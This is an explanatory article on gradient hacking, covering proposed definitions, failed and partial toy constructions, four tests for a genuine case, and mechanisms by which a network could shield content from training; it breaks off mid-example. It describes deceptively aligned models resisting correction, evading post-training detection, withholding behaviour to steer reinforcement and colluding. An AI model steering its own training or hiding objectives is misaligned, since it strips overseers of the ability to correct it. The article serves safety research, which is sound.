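# When does a toy network count as a genuine gradient hacker?

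## Gradient hackers, toy networks and the four tests

A gradient hacker is a hypothetical neural network whose own computation steers its training updates to preserve something that training would otherwise change. The idea comes from AI safety research, where the worry is that a network could pick up an unwanted objective and then keep it through the training that should remove it. Since 2021, several researchers have tried to find out whether this is possible by building a toy network that does it. A toy network is one small enough for a person to inspect every weight and its role.

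Toy networks that keep something fixed during training are easy to make, and most are uninteresting. For instance, a designer can switch off the gradient in the training code, and then any value will stay fixed. The criteria for deciding which toy networks count as genuine gradient hackers depend on how training works.

### How training changes a network

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, the trainer chooses a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs on the training data get worse. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Gradient descent multiplies each of these rates by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the corresponding weight. It then computes a new gradient and repeats.

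Computing the gradient on the whole dataset is slow, so trainers normally use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates it at each step from a small random sample of the data, a minibatch. The difference between the minibatch gradient and the gradient on the whole dataset is the gradient noise. Trainers often add weight decay as well, a rule that shrinks every weight towards zero at each step. Together these give a single update rule:

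new weight = old weight − rate × (minibatch gradient + decay × old weight)

If a weight is 2, its minibatch gradient is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1 and the weight decay is 0.01, the new weight is 2 − 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.01 × 2), or 1.948. Weight decay can change a weight even when its gradient is zero. In this example, it would reduce the weight to 1.998 after one step and to about 0.74 after a thousand. "Base loss" here means the loss that the trainer set, without the weight-decay term.

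The gradient is also local: it depends only on the slope of the loss at the present weights. Training can therefore settle at a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss, even though some distant setting would do better. Networks stop at such points without steering their training. To show more than that, a demonstration needs training pressure, meaning a gradient that would move the protected content (the value, behaviour or objective that is supposed to survive) if nothing were guarding it. The experimenter can check for this pressure with an unprotected control, a copy with the same architecture and content but no working guard, trained in the same way. If the content survives in the copy too, the guard made no difference to its survival.

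### Where the term comes from

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) was the first to use the word "hack" in this context, in a footnote. The paper is about mesa-optimizers, which are trained networks that themselves pursue an objective by searching among possible outputs or plans for those that score well on a standard they represent internally. Gradient descent produces such a network because its outputs give a low loss, but its objective may still differ from the trainer's.

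Hubinger and his co-authors argued that a mesa-optimizer whose objective extends beyond the next weight update would have a reason to avoid modification. It might then perform well in training only to avoid being changed, which they called deceptive alignment. In a footnote, they suggested that such a network might try to "hack" its own gradient, for example by making itself more brittle to changes in its objective. They described their work as still speculative.

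Hubinger (2019) named the phenomenon and discussed it more fully that October in *Gradient hacking*. In his scenario, developers have tools that can detect deceptive reasoning inside a network, but running them takes so many resources that the developers use them only once, after training. A deceptive network that knew this could try to steer its own updates so that the final version kept the deceptive behaviour as a fixed habit, without any of the reasoning the tools could detect.

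Hubinger thought this was less difficult than it sounds because gradient descent is local. The network only has to create a ridge in the loss next to its current weights, not move the minima. He suggested it could do this by checking its own objective and deliberately failing if the check did not pass. Other writers have since defined the term differently, including Ngo (2022) in *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples*. Ngo later called the reinforcement learning version "exploration hacking". In reinforcement learning, a network's outputs help determine which experience it trains on next, which gives it another way to influence its training. Toy networks usually address the harder case of supervised learning, where the dataset is fixed and the network cannot affect it.

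### Attempts to build one

A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody can say what most of them do. If such a model kept some behaviour through training, an observer would struggle to tell whether the model's own computation had protected the behaviour or whether training had never pushed against it. In a toy network, the designer can compute every entry of the gradient and see what keeps a value from changing. Building the network by hand also lets the designer study whether any setting of the weights could be a gradient hacker, without asking whether training would ever produce one.

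*Obstacles to gradient hacking* (Gao, 2021) summarises an early attempt that came out of a long discussion among members of EleutherAI, an open research collective. In the design they mostly considered, one part of the network does the trainer's task and a second part works on a different objective, which the designer has stored in the weights. A third part, the enforcement mechanism, distorts the first part's output more when the second part does worse at its objective. They hoped that gradient descent could then reduce the distortion only by making the second part better at that objective.

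But gradient descent has simpler ways to reduce it. It can make the stored objective easier, until the objective is a constant that anything satisfies, or it can weaken the enforcement mechanism until the distortion disappears. The designer has to prevent both changes while still letting the gradient pass back through these parts to the one meant to learn. The group's best suggestion for the enforcement mechanism was to exploit some hard-coded structure in the architecture. They found no good example and no proof that none exists. A reply under the post, apparently by Gao, said the aim was a handcrafted set of weights, in a reasonably ordinary architecture, that would keep learning an objective of the designers' choosing under SGD, and that they had not achieved this.

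Beren Millidge reported a similar failure in 2023, after spending what he considered a reasonable amount of time trying to construct toy gradient hackers by hand. He thought he failed because gradient descent adjusts the would-be hacker's internal circuitry, inputs and connections to the output simultaneously, so it acts against any part that raises the loss in all these places at once. He also acknowledged that he might not have been inventive enough, a caveat that applies to Gao's group too. Two failures by capable people suggest that the problem is hard, but they don't come close to proving it impossible.

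In March 2023, in *Challenge: construct a Gradient Hacker*, Larsen and Kwa gave a formal definition and asked for a network that meets it or a proof that none exists. The network must read its own weights as part of its input. It must have a target setting of the weights that is not the best available one, and training must carry it to that target even after a small displacement. Some of its internal activations must also compute the gradient. No reply supplied such a network or a proof. One commenter proposed a layer that estimates the gradient but connects to nothing else, which technically meets the last requirement. Larsen and Kwa had meant to exclude this, and a follow-up in the thread tightened the wording so that the gradient computation has to connect to the output.

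Some later or looser claims of success do exist. The post *A toy model of gradient hacking* contains a result on paper about a mixture of two models, a good one with zero loss and a bad one. Let w be the good model's share, and let f(w) be the bad model's loss, which varies with that share. If the losses simply add in proportion, the mixture's loss is (1 − w) × f(w). Now choose

f(w) = (ε + δ) / (1 − w) − δ

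with ε and δ small and positive. The mixture's loss works out as ε + δw. This falls as w falls, so gradient descent drives the good model's share to zero, although the good model alone would have had no loss at all.

The algebra is sound, but it leaves out most of what made Gao's problem difficult. Training adjusts only the two mixing weights, not the inside of the bad model. The post's author conceded that he had not explained how the bad model would arise or how it could compute f. The assumption that losses add is also doubtful. A commenter pointed out that if the data lie on the line y = x + 1, the models y = x and y = x + 2 are both wrong everywhere, but their average is exactly right. The author accepted the point and said he was struggling to find a concrete task where the losses would add.

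Research on data theft has come closer to a working mechanism by engineering base models in which certain weights capture one example from a later user's fine-tuning data and then stop updating. It is debatable whether storing an example this way counts as steering one's own training. In *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?*, Fiora Starlight (2026) develops a more ambitious suggestion by the writer Janus, that Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus owes its unusually good values to a benign kind of gradient hacking. But Claude 3 Opus is a full-sized language model, and nobody can trace the part each weight plays in it, so it cannot serve as the missing toy example.

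In March 2026, *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* reported that convincing empirical evidence of gradient hacking was still lacking. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, further training on questions paired with correct answers.) The paper draws on work in tamper resistance, a related field in which developers train a model so that later fine-tuning will not remove its safety properties. One such method, which optimises the weights directly for this purpose, consistently fails within several hundred fine-tuning steps. The paper argues that if developers with full control of the optimizer cannot find weights that resist fine-tuning, a network that can act only through its activations and outputs should find it even harder. It acknowledges that tamper resistance may simply be an immature technique.

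### The four tests

Four requirements separate a genuine demonstration from the trivial ones. The "guard circuit" here means the part of the network whose computation is supposed to keep the protected content in place.

1. The network's own computation must cause the protection, which excludes a network that keeps its content because someone switched the gradient off in code.
2. The protection must survive noisy gradients, steps of finite size and weight decay. A value that holds only in idealised, noiseless training fails here.
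3. It must cost little base loss, since a network that is useless at its task can resist training simply by being useless.
4. The guard circuit must be able to protect content that the designer did not hard-code. One that can hold only the constant written into it does not qualify.

None of the sources discussed here sets out all four tests, and researchers have not agreed on them as a standard. The tests come from objections people raised to particular attempts.

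The first test guards against crediting the network with protection that the programmer built in. Gao's list of ways to protect part of a network includes relying on structure built into the architecture and using a stop-gradient, an operation that passes a value forward but sends no gradient back. Both can work, but protection is architectural if it comes from wiring or training code and would be there whatever values the weights had. Built-in protection also came up under Larsen and Kwa's challenge, when a commenter objected that the disconnected layer's parameters could drift freely and the answer was to hard-code them.

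The second test draws on an exchange about redundancy in the discussion of Gao's post. A commenter proposed giving the network two separate pieces of logic, each sufficient to produce the desired output. Changing any single weight in either piece then makes no difference to the output, so the gradient for each of those weights should be close to zero. The commenter added the condition "if we ignore regularization", which is a large concession, because weight decay, a form of regularization, shrinks both pieces even when the gradient is zero. Another participant objected that gradient descent changes many weights at once, so robustness to single changes guarantees little. Larsen and Kwa's definition is stricter, since it requires the network to return to its target after being displaced. But they assumed gradient flow, an idealisation in which training proceeds continuously instead of in steps,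 so a network could meet their definition and still fail under the update rule used in practice.

Gao's list also includes the simplest way to fail the third test. If a subnetwork's output is multiplied by zero before anything uses it, no gradient reaches the subnetwork, but as Gao noted, the subnetwork can't affect anything either. Replying to the 2023 challenge, James Payor offered what he called a troll example on the same principle, a fully connected network with every weight and bias set to zero. The gradient for a weight is the product of the signal coming into it and the error signal coming back. If the network has at least one hidden layer and the usual rectified activations, at least one of these signals is zero for every weight. Only the last layer's bias can change, which only shifts the output to a different constant. Another commenter observed that the example also fails on stability,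 because weights pushed slightly away from zero will not return to it.

The fourth test comes from the reply to the redundancy proposal. Suppose a smooth function C combines the outputs of two copies of a subnetwork and sends no gradient back to either copy whenever the two agree. When both output x, the slope of C(x, x) is the sum of the two partial derivatives, which is zero for every x, so C(x, x) is constant. The rest of the network therefore receives the same value from C whatever function the copies compute, as long as they agree. According to the reply, this is a problem if the scheme is meant to give stability to different possible functions. A guard circuit needs a reference value to detect changes in the protected content, and if the designer has to type that value in, the circuit protects only that one number.

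The tests do not require the network to know anything about gradient descent. One commenter told Gao's group that their work could not count as exhibiting gradient hacking, because a real case would need a network that can model SGD. The person who replied, apparently Gao, disagreed.

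## Published definitions and whether the network must model its own training

The commenter and Gao disagreed because they used different definitions. Gao's aim in *Obstacles to gradient hacking* did not depend on what the network knew about SGD, whereas the commenter thought that a network without a model of SGD could at most demonstrate techniques a gradient hacker might use. Researchers have published several definitions since 2019, most of which fall between these two positions. The most exact is by Thomas Larsen and Thomas Kwa.

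### The Larsen–Kwa definition

In *Challenge*, Larsen and Kwa consider a feedforward network, one in which signals travel only from input to output. Its trainable weights form a list, θ. For each example x in a fixed dataset, the network produces a single number f(x, θ), and the loss is the average squared difference between that number and the correct answer y:

L(θ) = average over the dataset of (f(x, θ) − y)²

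The network also receives θ as input, alongside x. If θ contains m trainable weights and x contains d numbers, the first layer needs at least d + m connections, one for each input number. That is more than the number of trainable weights, so Larsen and Kwa allow weight sharing, where several connections use the same trainable number. The loss depends on θ through both the input and the connections, and the gradient includes both, so the network can't shield a weight from training by reading it as data.

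Training follows gradient flow on the whole dataset. A network, a dataset and an end point θg together count as a gradient hacker if they meet three conditions:

- **Suboptimality.** Some other setting of the weights has a lower loss than θg.
- **Convergence.** There is a distance ε such that training ends at θg from every starting point closer to it than ε.
- **Gradient computation.** At each of those starting points, some of the network's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to its output) average over the dataset to the gradient of the loss at that point.

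Larsen and Kwa wanted to capture the intuition that a gradient hacker knows where it wants to go and chooses its outputs so that the gradient takes it there.

Ordinary networks can meet the suboptimality and convergence conditions. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so if training reaches θg from every nearby starting point, θg must have the lowest loss in that neighbourhood. In other words, it is a local minimum. Take a network with one weight, w, and suppose the slope of its loss is

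w × (w − 1) × (w − 3)

This loss has minima at w = 0 and w = 3, with a hump between them at w = 1. If the loss at w = 3 is zero, the loss at w = 0 is 2.25. At w = 0.5 the slope is 0.625, so training lowers the weight. At w = −0.5 the slope is −2.625, so training raises it. From any starting point within a distance of 1 of 0, the weight ends at 0, although the loss is much lower at 3. Nobody would call this gradient hacking, but only the definition's gradient-computation condition distinguishes a gradient hacker from a network stuck in a local minimum.

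### The loopholes

John Wentworth, the commenter who proposed the disconnected layer, meant it as an addition to a network that already has a bad local minimum. In the one-weight example, the layer could read w from the input and compute

a × w³ + b × w² + c × w

with a = 1, b = −4 and c = 3, which is the slope multiplied out. The activations now equal the gradient. But if the designer deletes the layer, training still ends at 0 in exactly the same way.

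Another commenter, abhayesian, objected that the parameters could drift, which here means a, b and c. If something nudges a from 1 to 1.1, a stays there, because nothing uses the layer's result and so a receives no gradient. Training then doesn't return the network to its end point, which violates the convergence condition. The layer also computes the wrong gradient, giving 0.6375 instead of 0.625 at w = 0.5. Wentworth's remedy is to hard-code the three numbers. This removes them from θ, so training no longer has to restore them, and the network meets the definition because of constants its designer set.

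Larsen tightened the wording to require a fully connected network, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. He also had to restrict the weight sharing, because a rule that fixed some connections at zero would cut the layer off again. He suggested that the rule be differentiable and let each connection take any value between −1 and 1, but admitted that it was tricky to say exactly what to exclude.

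Connecting the layer makes the problem much harder. To compute the gradient of a squared error, a network would normally need the error on each example, e = f − y, which requires the correct answer y. Suppose a connection of strength v carries e to the output. The output becomes f + v × e, the new error is (1 + v) × e, and the loss is (1 + v)² times its old value. At v = 0, the slope of the loss with respect to v is twice the current loss, so gradient descent moves v towards −1, where every answer is correct. Larsen made the same argument in words. A small displacement opens a path from the network's internal copy of the answers to its output, and training along that path makes the network correct instead of returning it to the worse end point.

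A network may be able to avoid this, because its activations only have to average to the gradient. It could perhaps compute that average from its weights and a stored summary of the dataset, as the cubic above does, without computing the error on any single example. It is an open question whether a fully connected network could do this and remain stable.

Millidge argues in *Gradient hacking extremely difficult* (2023) that gradient descent acts on every connected part of a gradient hacker at once. This argument doesn't apply to Wentworth's original layer, but only because that layer is disconnected from the output and so has no influence on training.

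James Payor's all-zero network computes nothing, so it avoids the problem of stored answers, but it fails the convergence condition. In the smallest version, the output is v × max(0, u × x), both weights are zero, and the dataset has one example with x = 1 and y = 1. The gradient is zero for both weights. If both weights shift to 0.01, the output becomes 0.0001 and the gradient for each weight is about −0.02. Both weights then grow, accelerating at first, until training ends at u = v = 1 with zero loss. If only u shifts, to −0.01, the unit outputs zero and neither weight receives a gradient, so u stays at −0.01. The network doesn't return to zero in either case.

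Payor thought his example contained one basic ingredient of control over gradients. To build a true gradient hacker, he would try to make the network redirect the gradients by reconfiguring its later layers according to some model of its inputs, for instance by changing attention weights or pushing units into the flat part of their range. Such a network would perform a computation that acts on training, which even Larsen's tightened wording does not require.

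The convergence condition specifies where the weights end up, and the gradient-computation condition specifies what some activations equal, but the definition doesn't require those activations to cause the convergence. A computation can connect to the output and still have no effect on where training ends. To require causation, the definition would need to add that training would no longer reach θg if those activations took other values. An experimenter could check this by ablation, disabling the computation and training again.

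### What else the definition leaves out

The definition ignores gradient noise, weight decay and finite steps. It puts no cap on the loss at θg, which could be barely above the best available or so high that the network is useless. It also concerns one end point for one dataset, so a network that could hold only a single hard-coded setting would qualify.

The definition may be too narrow. Hubinger told Ngo, who was drafting an essay on the subject, that his biggest worry was a deceptive model with essentially perfect loss. The loss would put no pressure on such a model's objective, so the model would only have to resist drift from the randomness of SGD and from training's built-in tendency to favour some solutions over others. If its loss were exactly the lowest possible, the definition would exclude it for failing the suboptimality condition.

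Gao (2021), in *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking*, gave a contrived example of a network like this. It classifies handwritten digits perfectly, but also checks whether the input encodes the solution to RSA-2048, an unsolved factoring problem, and if so outputs a plan for turning the universe into paperclips. The training loss is the same with or without the extra behaviour. Ngo doubted that perfect loss mattered much in practice, since advanced systems will work in environments too complex to score perfectly on, and trainers can always set harder tasks. Larsen and Kwa's choice is safer for a toy demonstration, because a network with perfect loss would have no training pressure to resist.

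Stephen Fowler raised two other objections in the thread. He expected a proof in either direction to exploit the details of the definition and reveal little about real gradient hackers. One such detail is that the network reads all its own weights. Fowler thought a real gradient hacker would more likely have only clues about its parameters, which it might get from its own behaviour, perhaps as a short summary of how it responds to various inputs.

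His other objection was to the single end point in weight space. He thought the network should be able to move towards any weights that compute the same function. In an ordinary network with rectified units, for instance, a weight of 2 leading into a unit and a weight of 3 leading out of it have the same effect as weights of 4 and 1.5. Moving from the first pair to the second does not change the network's outputs, so moving back would not lower the loss. The convergence condition would count this as a failure even though the behaviour is intact. Fowler also wondered whether a gradient hacker would settle on one function at all. Training might preserve certain capabilities, including the capacity to gradient hack, while everything else in the network kept changing.

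Gao had already proposed a definition closer to what Fowler wanted. He suggested defining gradient hackers, for a given objective, as regions of weight space where networks tend to get better at that objective during training. A region can contain many equivalent networks and allow irrelevant weights to drift. Gao said he was still working out how to formalise this. For a toy network, the practical solution is to specify the protected content in advance, such as a stored number or a particular response to a particular input, and measure only that.

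### Definitions based on purpose and knowledge

Hubinger's original 2019 definition describes a gradient hacker as a deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer that purposefully acts in ways that cause gradient descent to update it in a particular way. Very few networks could satisfy this definition, because it requires internal search, deception and the aim of influencing the updates.

In *Thoughts on gradient hacking* (2021), Ngo no longer required internal search or deception. His definition covers any model that deliberately thinks in ways that guide gradient descent to update it in the directions it desires. *Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work* (2022) likewise describes a model that becomes aware of its training process and then tries to influence it. Words like "deliberately" and "desires" are hard to apply to a network of twenty weights, and neither post explains how to do so.

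Ngo's later definition, in his 2022 post *Gradient hacking*, avoids those words and has two parts. The model must know something about possible training trajectories that the training algorithm is not using when it chooses updates, and it must use this knowledge to influence its training over the medium term. Gradient descent is local, so a model that somehow knew about a better or worse region further away would have knowledge that the algorithm lacked.

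Ngo gave several tentative examples. At a saddle point, where the loss is flat but falls away on either side, a small push can decide which way training goes, so a model might choose its output there to steer training. Another example involves a recurrent network, which processes its input one step at a time and learns from error signals passed back through those steps. These signals often fade on the way back, so a network that modelled this could do some of its reasoning in the early steps, where training would hardly affect it. Ngo described his intuitions about this case as particularly fuzzy and said he would not be surprised if it did not work.

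Ngo's definition and the Larsen–Kwa definition both involve knowledge of training, but of different kinds. Larsen and Kwa require the network to compute the gradient at its current weights. Gradient descent uses that information itself, so a network could meet their condition without any knowledge that would count under Ngo's. Ngo suggested that a model might know the order in which it will see its training data, which a network could use without computing a gradient.

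The definitions also differ on how long the effect must last. Larsen and Kwa require the network to converge to its end point as training continues without limit. Ngo accepts an influence that eventually disappears, because even a temporary effect might last until someone deploys the model or until it becomes capable enough to misbehave in other ways. He expected most effects to be temporary because he thought local minima were rare in large networks, and that without them gradient descent would eventually change the weights behind the decision to gradient hack.

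Two other definitions do not require the network to represent anything about the training process. Millidge defines a gradient hacker as a subnetwork that steers gradients to protect itself, and Gao's definition uses regions of weight space that depend only on what happens during training.

Reviewers of Hubinger's 2019 post discussed whether gradient hacking requires planning or knowledge of SGD. One reviewer did not want the definition to require an inner optimizer. They imagined that a large untrained network already contains many rough models, a few of which happen to describe SGD. Any part of the network that used such a model to fail badly whenever SGD favoured a competitor might be more likely to survive, even though nothing in the network was planning ahead. The reviewer compared the result to cancer. A second reviewer, who was working with Hubinger to find experimental evidence, replied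 that even the knowledge of SGD might be unnecessary, because the network probably just has to be very brittle to any change to sit at a local minimum.

### Should the definition require a model of training?

That brittle network is a good reason to require that a gradient hacker model SGD. A network may sit at a flat spot or in a steep-sided minimum for reasons unrelated to what it contains, and the all-zero network shows how little it needs to do to get there. The requirement would exclude such passive cases.

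The all-zero network can be excluded without a modelling requirement, because it has no computation of its own that causes the protection. A harder case is a guard circuit that computes something, such as the difference between the protected content and a reference value, but has no information about training. The circuit actively protects its content, but anyone who discovers how it works can change the training procedure so that the protection fails. A network with a model of training might respond to the change. Hubinger's deceptive network is dangerous partly because it models how its developers train and inspect it, so researchers can learn little about that scenario from a circuit that only compares two numbers.

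The argument against requiring the network to model its own training is that if training cannot remove an error, the trainer has a problem whether or not the network understands why. The reviewer who proposed the brittle network made this point to the one who had called the cancer-like case "benign", saying that anything that helps stop training from correcting a discrepancy sounded extremely dangerous. He was also more interested in how gradient hacking might arise below the level of intelligence needed to plan it, because he expected such examples to be easier to interpret and study. A strict modelling requirement would delay this work until networks were so large that nobody could trace their weights.

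Knowledge is also a loose criterion, and Ngo noticed that his own definition included cases that did not seem to belong. A model might know that taking over a data centre would earn it a high reward but never try, because it has learned to obey people. It has knowledge that the training algorithm is not using, and its restraint affects what it learns next, so it counts as a gradient hacker under his definition. Yet it is just pursuing a goal it has learned. Ngo also gave the example of people who reason about their goals to make them more coherent, knowing that the results will become ingrained. He concluded that gradient hacking might not be a very natural category.

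In toy networks, a "model of SGD" can also be almost nothing. A designer could store the learning rate as a single constant and claim that the network represents its training. Wentworth's layer computes the exact gradient but has no effect. Requiring the network to contain a model would admit both of these examples while excluding an effective guard circuit that had no model.

For these reasons, it is better to treat a toy network's use of a model of its own training as a separate property. A network that passes the four tests without using such a model is still a gradient hacker in the sense used here, because its own computation steers its updates. A network that does use one is closer to what Hubinger and the commenter had in mind. But someone who claims that a network uses such a model needs to show that the protection depends on the model, which can be tested by experiment.

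### Testing whether the guard uses a model of training

The experiment is to change how training works, for example by switching the optimizer, altering the learning rate or setting a new training target, and see whether the guard circuit's computation adapts. This test is based on the causal definition of agency in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). *Discovering Agents* proposes that agents are roughly systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently.

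Kenton and colleagues contrast a firm with a rock. The firm sets its price to maximise profit, and would probably change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. It reduces the flow of water as well as anything designed to do so, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so they do not consider it an agent.

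Kenton and colleagues make the idea precise with a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The squares are icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. Choosing left gives 0.3. If the experimenter swaps the probabilities for the cheese and lets the mouse find out over repeated trials, a mouse that is after the cheese will switch to left. Kenton and colleagues also check the case where the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up. The mouse should then stop responding to the position of the cheese, because responding would achieve nothing.

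In the gradient-hacking version, the guard circuit's output corresponds to the mouse's choice, the weight update to the move across the ice, and the survival of the protected content to the cheese.

A simple guard circuit shows what the test can detect. Let g be the gap between the protected content and its reference value. Training pressure contributes a gradient of 1, which pushes the content down, and the guard circuit raises the loss in such a way that it contributes a gradient of k × g. For simplicity, ignore the fact that training also changes the guard circuit. Each step then gives

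new g = g − rate × (1 + k × g)

With a learning rate of 0.1 and k = 10, the gap goes to −0.1 in a single step and stays there. If the trainer then raises the learning rate to 0.3, a gap of exactly −0.1 would still persist, but any deviation from it would reverse direction and double at every step. Starting from −0.11, the gap would go to −0.08, then −0.14, then −0.02, with the swings continuing to grow. A guard circuit that took the new learning rate into account could reduce k to 5, and the gap would then settle at −0.2, with any deviation halving at each step. A circuit that keeps k at 10 whatever the learning rate isn't using a model of training.

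Changing only the training target is less informative here. If the pressure reverses, the same circuit with the same k holds the gap at +0.1 instead of −0.1, because it responds to where the content is, whatever moved it. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat with the same limitation. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would not adapt, so by their account it is not an agent. The most useful changes to training therefore alter how the guard circuit's output affects the updates. The experimenter could change the learning rate or try an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient, so that increasing the penalty would have no further effect once it outweighed the training pressure.

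The thermostat also shows how the test could give a false positive. If its designers had known about the altered heater, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it as together forming an agent. The same is true of a handcrafted network whose designer picks a new k for each learning rate, because the designer is doing the adapting. Gradient descent could also retune the guard circuit as training continues, and an observer might mistake this for the network's own response.

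To avoid both problems, the experimenter should keep the weights the same and compare the guard circuit's output under the two training procedures before any update. The network also needs information about which procedure applies, perhaps through an input that gives the learning rate or a record of its recent weight changes. Otherwise, a failure to adapt could just mean that the network lacked this information. The design that Gao's group mostly considered derives everything from the weights and the training examples and has no such input, so even a working version could not have passed this test.

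The control from the mouse experiment is useful here too. The experimenter tells the network about the new learning rate, but also stops the guard circuit's output from affecting any update and tells the network so. If the circuit still changes its output in the same way, it is probably reacting to the number in the input and not to how the change would affect the protected content. Kenton and colleagues treat adapting to a change's consequences as a test for goal-directed influence, so it is a reasonable way to interpret Hubinger's "purposefully" without deciding what a network wants.

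### Credit hacking, exploration hacking and reinforcement learning

When Ngo published his two-part definition, he used "gradient hacking" for every case in which a model exploits knowledge that its training algorithm is not using. He now calls all such cases "credit hacking", after credit assignment, the process by which a training algorithm determines which parts of a model's behaviour to reinforce or weaken.

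Within credit hacking, he reserves "gradient hacking" for methods that exploit gradient descent itself, such as choosing an output at a saddle point to steer training in a particular direction. The cases that exploit reinforcement learning became "exploration hacking". For example, a model may know that a sequence of actions would earn a high reward but avoid it, so training can't reinforce the sequence until the model performs it by chance. Some credit hacking fits neither group. For instance, several models trained against one another might agree on which of them will win each round and so control which behaviours training reinforces.

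Gao drew the line in a similar place, although his reasoning concerned the loss. With a fixed dataset, the loss for every possible setting of the weights is determined before training begins. A network's weights determine where it sits on this loss landscape, but nothing it computes can change the landscape's shape. Gao argued that people who describe a gradient hacker as reshaping the loss are usually picturing the loss as a function of only the other weights, with the hacker's own weights held fixed, whereas real training changes those weights too. The landscape itself can change when the training data are not fixed, as in reinforcement learning, or when a model keeps learning from the internet and people repost its outputs there. Gao was unsure which of these cases should count as gradient hacking.

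*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for language models between exploration hacking, in which a model manipulates the distribution of its training data, and gradient hacking, which acts on the optimisation directly.

Ngo pointed out that reinforcement learning theory usually assumes that the environment and the model's memory reset after each episode. If a model can leave itself messages that survive the reset, and reading them makes it more likely to gradient hack, the messages may permanently change the loss it faces. An experiment on a toy network that relied on such messages would need a control in which the experimenter erased them between episodes. If the network then failed to protect the content from training, the protection had depended on the messages and not on the weights alone.

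## Protection caused by the network's own computation

A network passes the first test only if its own computation causes the protection. Content can also survive training because of the wiring or the training code, or because the weights happen to be where the gradient is close to zero. An observer who checks only whether the content is still there afterward can't tell these cases apart.

### Wiring, passive weights and guard circuits

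Architectural protection is the easiest kind to recognise, because anyone can find it by reading the code. For example, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes GRAFT, a method that trains two adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model. When the system detects a reward hack, where the model earns a high reward in a way its trainers did not intend, the training code does not update one of the adapters on that example. The code would do the same whatever the adapter's weights were.

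GRAFT updates both adapters on the hacks it fails to detect. The paper suggests that the unshielded adapter may absorb some of these updates. If that adapter already contains features relevant to hacking, an update may strengthen those features instead of creating new ones in the shielded adapter. This effect would depend on the weights, so one system could be protected by both its code and its weights. But absorption is only a possible mechanism, and the paper's exploratory experiments did not find the strong difference in gradient size between adapters that earlier work had reported.

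Protection is passive when a network's weights make training ineffective without the network monitoring anything. In *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019) rearranged a network's initial weights without changing its architecture. On Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, this cut accuracy after training from over 90% to about 50%.

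*Meta learning to gradient hack* (Pope, 2021) describes a more extreme case, a network trained to output 1 for every input and to keep doing so when retrained to output sin(x). Each step of gradient descent is differentiable, so Pope could retrain the network for 70 to 120 steps, measure how far its output had moved from 1, and work backwards through those steps to adjust the starting weights so that the output would move less. After 100,000 rounds of this, the output stayed flat throughout retraining. An ordinary network's output began to bend towards the sine curve within ten steps.

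Pope first thought the cause was the size of the weights, some of which exceeded 100,000, so that normal training steps hardly changed them. In the comments, Hubinger asked whether longer training would succeed. Pope tried 10,000 steps at a learning rate 10,000 times higher, and separately a penalty that brought the weights back to roughly normal sizes. The network still did not learn the sine curve. He then inspected the activations and found that all the values reaching the last set of rectified units were negative. Rectified units output zero for negative inputs, so the final layer received only zeros and nothing but its bias could change. The bias changed, and the output drifted from 1.68 to about 1 over 70 steps. Pope's procedure had found a starting height that allowed for this drift.

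Gao had suggested in the comments that saturated units might be responsible, and he explained why the method has little practical use. A rectified unit is protected from gradients only when it passes no information, so the method can protect only parts of a network that do nothing during training. Units with two flat regions, such as sigmoids, could each pass one bit and stay protected, but Gao said that nobody uses them any more.

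Nothing in Pope's network compares its output with a reference value. A guard circuit has to make this comparison or an equivalent one, and the result must affect the loss in a way that pushes the content back.

### Gao's four routes

*Obstacles to gradient hacking* mixes these sources in its list of ways to protect part of a network. Gao's first route uses structure that is hard-coded in the architecture instead of learned. This is protection by wiring, and it limits the designer to what the architecture provides.

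The second route, the stop-gradient, can be architectural or passive. An explicit stop-gradient operation is architectural because it belongs to the training code. So is the version Gao noticed in reinforcement learning for language models, where the model's outputs become discrete words before they return to the model as input, and no gradient passes through that conversion. A network might also learn a passive weight setting that implements a staircase function, which passes its input through in many small steps and has zero slope on each. Gao doubted that a network could easily learn such a staircase, or that it would remain stable.

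Gao also wondered about rounding errors. A 16-bit number format rounds very small gradients to zero, so training software usually multiplies the loss by a large factor, which it reduces if any gradient becomes too large to represent. A network that produced enormous gradients in one place might force the factor down enough that gradients elsewhere round to zero. The network's computation would contribute to this protection, but only by exploiting the number format, and the effect would disappear if the trainer switched to 32-bit numbers.

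The third route is to make another component depend on the protected part. If the part's current weights are nearly the best possible for that component, a small change will raise the loss and training will reverse it. This is the only one of the four routes that could involve a guard circuit, but it does not have to. If a component needs a certain value to do its ordinary work, training preserves the value because it is useful, and there is no pressure to resist. Gao objected that the component may work better with different weights in the protected part, in which case training will move the part to those weights. He thought the arrangement looked unstable in general.

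The last way to protect part of a network is to multiply its output by zero. This is wiring if the zero is a constant in the code, and a passive setting if it is a weight. A zero weight usually doesn't protect the part for long. Suppose a subnetwork outputs 2, this output is multiplied by a weight z = 0, and the error signal from the loss is 1. The subnetwork's weights receive no gradient, but z receives a gradient of 2 × 1 = 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, z becomes −0.2 after one step, and from then on gradients can reach the subnetwork.

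### A guard circuit with two weights

A small artificial example, designed only for illustration, shows what the third route can achieve. The network has a constant input of 1 and two trainable weights, a and g. The first output is a. The task wants this output to be 0, but the protected content is a = 1. A hidden unit subtracts the reference value, 1, from a, and g carries the difference to a second output:

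second output = g × (a − 1)

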